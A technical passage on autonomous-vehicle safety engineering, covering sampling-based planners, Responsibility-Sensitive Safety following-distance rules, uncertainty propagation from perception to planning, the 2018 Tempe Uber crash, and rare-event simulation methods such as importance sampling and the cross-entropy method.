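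A danger that the vehicle model leaves out will not appear in any rollout. Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy*, compared two models for off-road driving in 9,900 simulated and 48 physical trials. The older model assumes that all the tyres stay on the ground, so it cannot predict a rollover caused by hitting a bank at speed. Their sampling-based planner had fewer rollovers with a model that allows the tyres to leave the ground. Nye, Triest and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning*, show that similar commands produce different paths on ice, flat dirt and a downhill slope. Their model looks up the terrain at each predicted position. In tests on a real vehicle at over 10 m/s, it reduced the largest deviation from the intended path by 25%.

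Drone tests have examined obstacle avoidance more directly. A drone using a variant called *AERO-MPPI* (2025) replanned onboard ten times a second and flew through obstacle layouts that included a pillar and a wall. In *BR-MPPI* (2025), a modified version of MPPI flew through a narrow corridor that ordinary MPPI could not enter. In *MP-MPPI* (2026), ordinary MPPI collided once in 100 runs through a field of obstacles, and a modified version did not collide. A difference of one collision is too small to show that the modified version is safer. A controller with a 3% chance of colliding on each run would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a collision.

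### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Worst-case rules depend on what other road users could do, however unlikely. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua wrote the paper while working at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology.

No rule can prevent every crash. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot escape if one swerves into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. Its formulas express common-sense rules such as not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where the view is limited.

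The rule for following another car shows how this works. Let the rear car travel at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The front car may brake suddenly, but with a deceleration of at most B. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at a rate a until then. It then brakes with a deceleration of at least b, which is smaller than B. The distances are:

- Rear car while responding: v_r ρ + ½aρ², by which time its speed is v_r + aρ
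- Rear car while braking: (v_r + aρ)² / (2b)
- Front car while braking: v_f² / (2B)

Because the front car brakes harder, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. The rear car therefore avoids a collision if the initial gap is larger than

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

As an illustration, let both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The required gap is 12.75 + 67.6 − 39.1 = 41 metres. It changes considerably with the assumptions:

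| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 41 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 49 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 80 m |
| Rear car is sure to brake at 7 m/s² or more | 22 m |
| Rear car is only sure to brake at 3.5 m/s² | 70 m |

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car has the response time ρ to react. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction. Each dangerous period begins with a gap of d, which is enough to prevent a collision during that period, and ends with a safe gap or a stationary car. With several vehicles nearby, the car calculates the limit on its acceleration for each one and follows the strictest.

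*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that verifies every step of a proof, to confirm that the rules for motion along the lane prevent collisions within the model. The remaining doubt is therefore about the values chosen for parameters such as B. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, since a higher B covers more situations but makes the car more defensive. If B were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally.

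### Reachable sets and fallback manoeuvres

A *reachable set* contains every position that another road user could occupy at a given time, under stated limits on speed or acceleration. A plan that avoids all these sets is safe against any behaviour within the limits.

The method also works for people the car cannot see. The particle filter in the earlier example usually lost the pedestrian behind the parked van, but a planner using reachable sets can assume that someone is there for as long as the van hides the space. If the car is 10 metres from the edge of the van and travelling at 10 m/s, it reaches the edge in one second. By then, a person walking at 1.5 m/s could be 1.5 metres into the road, and a child running at 4 m/s could be 4 metres into it. A path that leaves 2 metres of space is safe for the person walking but not for the running child.

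Palladino and colleagues used this idea on a small drone. Its controller finds the edges behind which someone could be hiding and surrounds them with a zone that grows over the 3-second plan:

radius at time t = safety distance + assumed speed × t

Any rollout that enters the zone gets the same penalty as one that hits an obstacle. This extra caution increased the drone's time to reach the goal in all three test flights, by 68% with a single wall, 23% with two walls and 4% with a pillar.

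These flights had no moving obstacles. In a simulation, the drone avoided an object that emerged from a hidden area, while a drone using ordinary MPPI collided with it. But the object moved at 0.4 m/s, the speed the controller assumed, and people usually walk about three times as fast.

Averaged rollouts can be unsafe, so Palladino and colleagues also gave the drone a *verified fallback*. Every rollout ends with a braking phase. Before the drone follows a new plan, the controller simulates it and checks that the drone would avoid all mapped obstacles and come to a stop. If the plan fails, the drone hovers at the last position that passed the check. As with RSS, this carries safety over from one cycle to the next. The check assumes that the vehicle model and the map are accurate.

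A car can do the same by following only plans that leave it able to stop safely at the end. Stopping is a less reliable fallback for a car than hovering is for a drone, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard. The car may have to reach the hard shoulder before stopping.

### Comparing rules with probability limits

Worst-case rules work without an estimate of how often people behave badly. If one driver in 1,000 brakes as hard as the rule allows for, a planner that samples 64 scenarios will usually not include that behaviour, but the RSS following distance always covers it.

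The guarantee holds only when its assumptions are true. For example, if the car in front hits a stationary lorry, it stops far more abruptly than its brakes would allow. A car following at the required 41 metres, and responding only as fast as the rule requires, would hit the wreck at about 20 m/s. Any overall safety claim must therefore account for the probability that such assumptions fail.

Rules can also be too cautious. In the merge from the first section, the other car was about six metres behind. A rule requiring the 41-metre gap calculated above would forbid the merge even if 999 drivers in 1,000 would yield, while a chance constraint of 1% would allow it.

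But a probability limit is reliable only if the model accurately estimates the probability of large errors, known as the tail of the distribution. Janson and colleagues note that under a bell curve, an error with a probability of one in 10,000 is only about 20% larger than one with a probability of one in 1,000, so a slightly wider margin appears to make a path much safer. The table assumes that a car's sideways errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and compares the bell curve with a heavier tail, in which the probability falls with the cube of the distance. The two are matched at a probability of one in 1,000.

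| Permitted probability of a larger error | Margin with bell curve | Margin with heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.62 m | 0.62 m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.74 m | 1.33 m |
| 1 in a million | 0.95 m | 6.2 m |

If the heavier tail is correct, a planner that assumes a bell curve and leaves 0.95 metres has a collision risk of about one in 3,600 instead of one in a million. The driving recordings described in the first section show that real traffic models contain errors of this kind.

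A planner can also combine the two approaches. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Partially Observable Environments* (Tas, 2023) presents one that weighs several manoeuvres by their probability but always keeps a fallback that satisfies a chance constraint. If the situation is too uncertain, the planner postpones the decision. In the merge, a car travelling at 25 m/s with four seconds of slip road left has 100 metres. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 62.5 metres to stop, so it can watch the other driver for up to 1.5 seconds before it must start braking or commit to the merge.

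## How errors pass from perception to decision

A limit on collision risk covers only the dangers represented in the planner's input. Each module in the car works from the previous module's output, which often leaves out much of what that module computed. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021) points out that the software that tracks other road users usually sends the predictor only its most likely estimate of where each one is and how it is moving.

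| Module | What it computes | What it often passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | A box for each object and a score for each class | Boxes above a score threshold, with one class each |
| Tracker | Position and speed, with variances | The most likely position and speed |
| Predictor | Possible paths with probabilities | The few most likely paths |
| Planner | Costs and risks of many manoeuvres | One path |

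The planner has to choose one path because the car can drive only one, but the other steps that discard information about uncertainty are design choices. For example, predictors typically still treat the bounding boxes and past paths they receive as exact, according to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025).

### Inherited and added uncertainty

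The *law of total variance* separates the uncertainty that a module inherits from the uncertainty it adds. If X is the module's input and Y its output, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])

The first term is the added part, the average spread of the output when the input is known exactly. The second is the inherited part, how much the expected output shifts as the input varies.

Suppose a tracker estimates a cyclist's speed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, and a predictor uses that estimate to forecast her position in three seconds. The uncertainty in her speed contributes a standard deviation of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 metres. She might also pedal harder or ease off, which contributes a standard deviation of 1 metre. The variances add to 2.25 + 1 = 3.25, so the true standard deviation is 1.8 metres. A predictor that receives only the best guess of her speed omits the first contribution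 and outputs 1 metre. If the errors follow a bell curve, that figure implies an error of more than 3 metres once in 370 predictions, but such errors occur about once in ten.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) applies the same law when it is unclear which detection belongs to which pedestrian. The law adds the variance of each detected position to the variance between the candidates. If two people stand 4 metres apart, are equally likely to be the tracked person, and each have a position uncertainty of 0.3 metres, the total variance is 0.09 + 4 = 4.09, a standard deviation of about 2 metres. The method then replaces both candidates with one bell curve that peaks midway between them, where neither person is standing.

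On recordings with real tracker output, passing on this variance made the forecasts more accurate and their uncertainty estimates more reliable. The researchers derive the uncertainty of each detection from the size of its box and its confidence score, and warn that it is only a rough indicator. They also train the predictor with errors that persist from one frame to the next, as real tracking errors do.

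### Best guesses, bell curves and samples

An approximation can match a distribution's variance and still get its tail probabilities wrong. Suppose a motorcyclist is 98% likely to stay in the middle of the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side, and 2% likely to drift into the middle of the car's lane. In both cases his sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and he and the car collide if their centres come within 1.3 metres of each other sideways. The table shows the collision probability a planner would calculate from different summaries of this distribution.

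| Information passed on | Calculated collision probability |
|---|---|
| Full distribution | 2% |
| Best guess | 0 |
| One bell curve with the correct mean and variance | 0.01% |
| 64 samples | 2% on average, but zero in 27% of planning cycles |

The bell curve understates the risk by a factor of nearly 200, although its standard deviation, 0.57 metres, is correct. At moderate distances it overstates the risk, putting the chance that the motorcyclist comes within 2.5 metres at 5.3% when it is 2.0%. A planner using the curve would leave too much room for small deviations and almost none for the large, dangerous one. Two bell curves, one for each manoeuvre, would solve the problem here, provided that the predictor accounts for both.

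Samples keep the shape of the distribution, but the planner has to check each plan against every sample. If the predictor draws 100 futures for each of 100 possible present situations, each plan needs 10,000 checks. Drawing one future per situation needs only 100 checks and still gives an unbiased estimate, but the sampling error is larger.

Samples also vary only as much as the model that produces them allows. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that generate video of possible futures from recorded driving. In one case, chosen to show the failure, the car ahead braked but none of the generated futures contained any braking. If a model's distribution were correct, the real gap to the car ahead would fall outside the range of 16 generated samples in 2/17 (11.8%) of cases, because each of the 17 values would be equally likely to be the smallest or the largest. *DriveOddsBench*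 found that the models understate their uncertainty by this measure.

### A Bayesian chain

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) proposed that every module should take a probability distribution as input and produce one as output. Neural networks would supply these distributions through Bayesian deep learning, which either puts a distribution over the network's weights, which dropout sampling can approximate, or trains the network to output its own uncertainty.

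In their example, a car approaches a junction while an oncoming car prepares to turn across its path. The perception system misses that the oncoming car is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. If it passes on a firm classification, the predictor has no basis for predicting a turn. The predictor can give the turn some probability, and the planner can slow the car down, if the perception system passes on its uncertainty instead.

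They also sketched how a predictor might use such information, by weighting each object's possible positions by the probability that the object exists. Suppose a detector gives a shape at the kerb a 30% chance of being a pedestrian, and a pedestrian there would step out 10% of the time. The planner should then allow for a 3% chance of someone in the road. If the system discarded detections below 50%, the planner would not allow for this risk at all.

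McAllister and colleagues acknowledged several difficulties. Passing on sets of samples is of limited use in real time, and they left open what representation would work better. Approximate Bayesian methods can understate the variance because they assume too much independence. A system that predicts first and then decides also ignores how other people react to the car. Its predictions for three to ten seconds ahead may give every part of the road some chance of being occupied, so the planner cannot find a clear path.

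A predictor does not necessarily use the uncertainty it receives. Ivanovic and colleagues later gave a predictor the tracker's variances as an extra input, and its forecasts remained overconfident. They blame the usual logarithmic training score, which for any single recording is best when the forecast puts all its probability on what happened. On average, the score is best when the probabilities are correct, but a network trained on a limited number of scenes can still learn to make overconfident forecasts.

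The remedy was a second training term that penalizes forecasts for differing from a bell curve centered on the true position, with the tracker's variance. In a test with a real lidar detector and tracker, the 99% region for forecasts one second ahead contained the true position 18% of the time with the original predictor and 61% with the added term. A version trained only on the second term reached 99%, but its inner region was far too wide and its forecasts strayed out of their lanes.

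Errors of this size matter when a planner uses a chance constraint, such as keeping the car out of an ellipse that should contain another vehicle's position with 99% probability. If the predictor gives half the true standard deviation, the ellipse contains the vehicle only 68% of the time. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that planning succeeded more often when the forecasts' confidence levels were close to correct, and that a lower position error did not necessarily help. Modest improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference to planning success.

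In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested two predictors with the same planner in simulated driving. The predictors differed only in whether they took in the probabilities of each object's class. The car's decisions carried forward from one step to the next, whereas many earlier tests put the car back on the recorded path at every step, so mistakes could not build up. The predictor designed for class probabilities led to better driving in complex scenes. However, the traffic data contained no class uncertainty, so the advantage may come more from how that predictor was trained than from information passed along during the drive.

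*Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (2024) reported that predictions became up to 15% more accurate when the predictor was also given the uncertainty in a map the car had built from its own sensors. *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) found that the gain comes mainly when a vehicle changes its motion abruptly, such as when it enters a bend. On a straight road at steady speed, the same information can make predictions worse.

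### End-to-end driving models

An *end-to-end* model learns the whole task, from sensor data to planned path, as one network. McAllister and colleagues saw an advantage in this, because a perception system trained separately may learn to outline clouds as carefully as the car in front. An early study, *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019), applied Bayesian neural networks to such a model. But training perception and planning together does not by itself pass uncertainty from one to the other. *SUPER-AD* (2025) argues that the planning part of these models cannot detect when perception is uncertain, and proposes giving the planner a detailed map of that uncertainty.

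A planner may also make poor use of what perception has found. UniAD, an end-to-end model, crashed in two thirds of the scenarios in a photorealistic simulator. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) left UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced its planner with each of sixteen textbook planners in turn. All sixteen used UniAD's own detections and forecasts, and nine drove better than the original. At least in those simulations, UniAD's perception therefore held enough information for better driving, but its learned planner did not use it.

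### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did with each detection.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
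|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

To predict an object's movement, the software assigned it a likely goal based on its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle or a bicycle. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other". Whenever the class changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions. It then had no history from which to calculate a speed, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as stationary.

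The car was 74 metres from the pedestrian 3.9 seconds before impact, travelling at about 20 m/s. The software limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly it could build up to that. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it could have stopped in time if the software had predicted at least about two seconds before impact that she would cross its path. The software recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to stop. It then delayed braking for one second, a delay intended to prevent needless emergency stops, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

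Keeping a probability for each class, as McAllister and colleagues proposed, would have avoided the resets. When the probability shifts from "vehicle" to "bicycle", the measured positions remain valid and still show an object crossing the road. But the designers had also left crossing away from a crosswalk out of a pedestrian's possible goals, and class probabilities would not have corrected that.

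Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to allow for such crossings. In the company's own simulation, the new version recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the crash. That version included other changes too, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping the history.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

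### Choosing the plan that looks safest

Even a planner with perfect inputs tends to underestimate the risk of the plan it chooses. Suppose it compares 20 plans, each with a true collision risk of 1%, and tests each with 100 independent rollouts. A given plan shows no collisions with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%. The probability that at least one of the 20 shows none is

1 − (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)²⁰ = 99.99%

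Suppose a planner uses simulated rollouts to estimate the risk of 20 candidate plans, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased before the choice, but picking the lowest favours plans that happened to draw easy rollouts. The planner can therefore put the chosen plan's risk at zero when the true risk is higher.

The same problem affects a limit on risk. Suppose all 20 plans have a true risk of 3% and the planner's limit is 1%, so it accepts any plan with at most one collision in 100 rollouts. Each plan passes 19% of the time. At least one passes in 98.7% of cycles, so the planner nearly always finds a plan that seems to meet the limit when none does.

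Retesting the chosen plan with fresh rollouts gives an unbiased estimate of its risk, but the bias returns if the planner responds to a failure by retesting the next plan, and so on until one passes. Testing all the plans on the same 100 futures helps if they tend to fail in the same ones, because a plan is then less likely to look better than the others by luck. However, the plans may then all look safe together. If the 20 plans with a 1% risk fail in exactly the same futures, there is a 37% chance that none of them shows a collision.

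More rollouts reduce this bias, but they don't correct errors in the model, and the planner also favors plans whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose the model estimates the risk correctly for 19 of 20 plans, but gives the last one a risk of 0.1%, the lowest of all, because it leaves out cyclists who swerve around potholes. With enough rollouts, the planner will choose that plan every time, and new rollouts from the same model will confirm the choice.

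### Redundancy and shared causes

Engineers can protect against errors in one perception system by adding another. Mobileye, the company behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, has argued for two complete systems, one that uses only cameras and one that uses only radar and lidar. If each misses a danger once in 10,000 hours on average and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Engineers can practically test each system to one failure in 10,000 hours, but they can't do the same for the combination at one in 100 million.

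The multiplication depends heavily on independence. Let p be each system's probability of failing in a given hour, and let β be the share of its failures that come from a cause that disables both. Then

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both fail once in about |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million hours |
| 0.01% | 50 million hours |
| 1% | 1 million hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours |

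If 1% of each system's failures have a cause that also makes the other fail, the two fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Tests would probably not reveal this, because in 100,000 hours of running side by side, each system would fail about ten times and the expected number of shared failures would be 0.1.

Using different sensors removes some shared causes of error. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera without affecting radar. But both systems can still fail together because of a power fault, an error in a map they both use, or training examples in which the same people labelled the same objects wrongly. Their outputs also have to be combined somewhere. Uber's car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and all of them fed one tracking process, which discarded the pedestrian's tracking history regardless of which sensor had supplied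 it.

The car's other protections were not independent either. Volvo had fitted its own automatic braking, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, this braking avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

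The last layer was the operator. People watch a machine less closely once it seems to work without their help, which the NTSB calls *automation complacency*. Operators are most likely to be looking away when a system rarely fails, so multiplying the system's failure rate by the operator's would again underestimate the chance that both fail.

### One error in every car

The same reasoning applies across a fleet. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new version of the driving software has a flaw that raises the crash rate from 1 to 10 per million miles. The expected rate is 1.9. If each of 1,000 cars had an independent 10% chance of the flaw, about 100 would have it, and the fleet's rate would almost certainly be between 1.6 and 2.2. But if every car runs the same version, either all have the flaw or none do. The expected number of crashes over ten million miles is then either 10 or 100, although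 the probability-weighted average is still 19.

The law of total variance gives the general result. If s² is the variance of errors that differ from car to car and c² the variance of the error they share, the average error over n cars has variance

c² + s²/n

Adding cars reduces only the second term. Human drivers also make many mistakes, but one driver's habit of following too closely is not copied into every other car.

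All of Uber's test Volvos were running the same software on the night of the crash, and the fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. A larger fleet would have encountered unusual situations sooner, but every car would have discarded an object's history in the same way. A single software update can remove such a flaw from every car or introduce a new one into all of them.

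## Estimating rare crashes by simulation

Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so developers want to find its flaws before they release it. One way is to let the software drive through simulated traffic many times and see how often it crashes. Each rollout x gets a danger score s(x), which is higher the closer the car came to a crash. Given a base distribution b of traffic situations and a threshold c, the developer wants to know

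p = P(s(x) ≥ c), with x drawn from b

By the relative-error formula, plain sampling needs about 100/p rollouts to estimate a crash probability p to within about 10%, or 100 million if p is one in a million. Importance sampling can need far fewer, but only if the engineer finds a good distribution q to draw from.

### The ideal sampling distribution

Let f(x) be 1 if rollout x crosses the threshold and 0 if it does not. Importance sampling averages the values b(x)f(x)/q(x). If every sample gave the same value k, the average would have no sampling error at all. That requires q(x) = b(x)f(x)/k. The probabilities under q must add up to one, and the total of b(x)f(x) is p, so k has to equal p:

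q*(x) = b(x) f(x) / p

The ideal sampling distribution is the base distribution restricted to failures. Every sample from it fails and has weight p, the probability of failure, so a single rollout would give the exact answer.

Nobody can use this distribution directly, because its formula contains p, which is unknown, and f, which indicates whether a situation ends in a crash. Evaluating f takes a rollout for each situation. The formula is still a useful guide because it implies that a good sampler should produce failures often and in the same proportions as the base distribution would.

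### A failure with a probability of one in a million

Suppose a scene contains one random quantity X, which follows a standard normal distribution, and the car crashes when X exceeds 4.75. The probability of a crash is 1.02 in a million, and plain sampling needs about 98 million samples to estimate it with a 10% relative error.

Now draw the samples from a bell curve of the same width centred on μ. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives the weight:

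w(x) = exp(μ²/2 − μx)

With μ = 4.75, half of the samples fail. A sample of exactly 4.75 has a weight of about 13 in a million, and a sample of 6 has a weight of 0.03 in a million. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, derive the number of samples needed. For a relative error r it is

N = (1/r²) × ( E_q[w² f] / p² − 1 )

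In this example, the average E_q[w² f] equals exp(μ²) × P(X > 4.75 + μ), which is 6.4 times p² when μ is 4.75. With r = 10%, N is (6.4 − 1) / 0.1², or about 540. The table shows the results for other centres.

| Centre of the samples | Share of samples that fail | Samples needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 1 in a million | 98 million |
| 2 | 0.3% | 39,000 |
| 4.75 | 50% | 540 |
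| 7 | 99% | 6,400 |
| 9 | Nearly all | 3.7 million |

The last row shows that a sampler can produce many failures and still give a poor estimate. Under the base distribution, most failures only just exceed 4.75, but samples centred on 9 rarely fall that close to the threshold. With 540 such samples, an engineer would typically get an estimate of about three in a billion, some 300 times too low. Almost the whole estimate would come from one or two samples with large weights. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns more generally that if the sampling distribution poorly matches the target, the weights become uneven and the estimate inaccurate.

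One precaution is to draw some samples from the base distribution as well. If 10% of all samples come from it, the overall sampling density q(x) is at least a tenth of the base density b(x) everywhere, so no weight b(x)/q(x) can exceed 10. The estimate is then never worse than plain sampling with a tenth as many samples.

Uneven weights are a much bigger problem in scenes with many variables, because a rollout's weight is the product of one factor per variable. O'Kelly and colleagues' model of human driving had 404 random parameters. If an engineer shifted the mean of each of 404 independent normal variables by only a tenth of a standard deviation, 1,000 rollouts would have an effective sample size of about 18. If each shift were a fifth of a standard deviation, ten million rollouts would have an effective sample size of about one.

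### The cross-entropy method

In the example, the engineer knew where the failures were. The *cross-entropy method* learns this from simulations. It starts with a family of distributions, such as bell curves with different centres, and looks for the member closest to the ideal distribution q*. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If no early sample reaches the failure threshold, there is nothing to learn from, so the method uses an easier threshold and raises it in stages:

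1. Draw samples from the current distribution, starting with the base distribution, and simulate each one.
2. Set a temporary threshold at the score that the most dangerous 10% reached. If it is above the real threshold c, use c instead.
3. Weight every sample above the temporary threshold by b(x)/q(x), where q is the current distribution.
4. Fit the next distribution to these weighted samples.
5. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches c. Then draw new samples from the final distribution and estimate p with the usual weights.

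For bell curves of fixed width, step 4 just moves the centre to the weighted average of the dangerous samples. The normal example then takes four rounds, if each round has enough samples to make its sampling error negligible.

| Round | Centre | Temporary threshold | Next centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 4.75 | 4.94 |

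A sampler centred on 4.94 also needs about 540 samples for a 10% error. With 1,000 samples per round, the whole procedure takes about 4,500 simulations instead of 98 million.

The result is limited by how well the chosen family of distributions can fit the failures. For example, a single bell curve fits poorly if failures are scattered among many different kinds of situations.

### Multilevel splitting

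*Multilevel splitting* also approaches the failure threshold in stages, but it does not need a family of distributions. It writes the small probability as a product of larger ones. For levels c₁ < c₂ < … < c,

p = P(s ≥ c₁) × P(s ≥ c₂ | s ≥ c₁) × … × P(s ≥ c | s ≥ last level)

A common version works as follows:

1. Draw samples from the base distribution, simulate them and keep the most dangerous 10%. The lowest score among these is the first level.
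2. Copy the survivors until the set is back to its original size. Change each copy slightly at random, and undo any change that takes it below the level. The changes must also follow rules that preserve the base distribution, so that ordinary situations stay more common than extreme ones.
3. Keep the most dangerous 10% of the new set, which gives the next level, and repeat.
4. When the next level would be above c, count the share of samples that reach c. Multiply this share by 10% for every level passed.

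In the normal example, the levels are about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and 4.26, and about a tenth of the last set exceeds 4.75. Multiplying the six fractions, each about 10%, gives a probability of about one in a million. If the copies were independent, reaching a 10% relative error would take about 5,400 samples at each of the six stages, or about 32,000 in total. The real number is higher because copies of the same survivor resemble one another. The method is much slower here than sampling from a well-centred bell curve, and at best about 3,000 times faster than plain sampling.

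A developer can also split a simulated drive partway through. When the drive's danger score first crosses a set level, for example when the gap to the next car falls below one second, the simulator saves the scene and continues it ten times with different random numbers. This suits crashes that develop gradually, but it helps little with a tyre that bursts without warning, because the danger score stays low until the tyre fails.

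### Lane changes and highway driving

Zhao and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to cars cutting in front of a computer-modeled car with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking, the latter based on a 2011 Volvo. The base distribution came from 173,692 lane changes in which the gap to the car behind was shrinking, all recorded in a project in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Three numbers described each lane change: the speed of the car cutting in, the gap, and the time until the cars would collide if they kept their speeds. The method calculated how much more often to sample small gaps and short times.

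One study estimated how often lane changes led to a crash, an injury or a *conflict*, in which the car came too close to the one cutting in. Its method needed 364 simulated lane changes to estimate the conflict rate to the chosen precision of 20% with 80% confidence, while plain sampling needed 5,900, about 16 times as many. The study's headline figures are much larger because they compare miles rather than lane changes.

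| Event | Miles of ordinary driving | Miles simulated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Moderate to fatal injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

The recorded cars drove an average of 7.6 miles between such lane changes, while each simulated conflict test covered about 70 metres. Leaving out the driving in between therefore accounts for a factor of about 170 in the first row, and importance sampling accounts for the remaining factor of 16. Both reduce the driving that has to be simulated, but a developer who already simulates only lane changes would gain only the factor of 16.

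Two later studies used recordings from the same project. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) aimed to fit rare behaviour better. When a single curve describes all lane changes, the ordinary ones determine its shape, and it can fit the dangerous ones poorly. The paper therefore divides the data into ranges and fits each separately. This improves the base distribution as well as the sampler, and the paper reports a speed-up of nearly 10,000 times.

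Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, made the sampler easier to interpret by describing drivers in terms of how much they cared about distance, time to collision and progress. Caring or not caring about each gives eight types, such as a driver who cuts in fast and close. Their method first looks for the type that causes the most dangerous events, then adjusts the driver within that type. They reported a 33% speed-up over the cross-entropy method, and an engineer can also see what kind of driver the software handles badly.

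These studies varied only two or three numbers per encounter. The highway study by O'Kelly and colleagues varied about 500, most of them parameters of the driving model. Its danger score was the shortest time to collision during the run. The researchers limited how far the cross-entropy method could move the average of each driving parameter to 0.01, so that the weights would not become too uneven or the drivers unrealistic.

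The learned sampler generated scenarios in which other vehicles boxed the car in and those behind it drove about 20% faster. Overall, it produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling, a result reported in the abstract as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. In tests of driving software that relied mainly on lidar, the variance of the estimate fell by a factor of 2 to 16.

These figures exclude the runs used to learn the sampler. For the lidar-based software, learning took 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000), and the estimate took another 100,000. The estimate for the rarest event had a standard error of 45%. By the relative-error formula, 600,000 plain runs would have given about 37%, so plain sampling would have done at least as well in this experiment with the same total number of runs. Learning a sampler is worthwhile when the event is rarer or when the developer can reuse the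 sampler. In a second test, on software that drove from camera images, simulations ran about 15 times slower, so the researchers used only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs to learn the sampler.

The danger score also affected which kinds of crash the method sampled most often. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which gives lower values for sideswipes than for front or rear collisions. The most extreme events therefore included many sideswipes. A developer more concerned about head-on crashes would need a different score.

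### Changing only the critical moments

In a one-minute drive among 20 vehicles that each choose an action ten times a second, a rollout's weight is the product of 12,000 factors, one per action. If a sampler changed the probability of every action even slightly, a few rollouts would have nearly all the weight. Most actions do not affect whether the car crashes, so the sampler can leave their probabilities unchanged.

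Feng and colleagues used this idea in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. Their program learned how the surrounding vehicles should behave to challenge the car under test. They trained it only on the rare critical moments and reported a speed-up of several orders of magnitude.

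Researchers from the same group explain how to choose the moments in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. At every time step, the simulator calculates a criticality for each manoeuvre that a nearby vehicle could make:

criticality = P(manoeuvre) × P(crash | manoeuvre)

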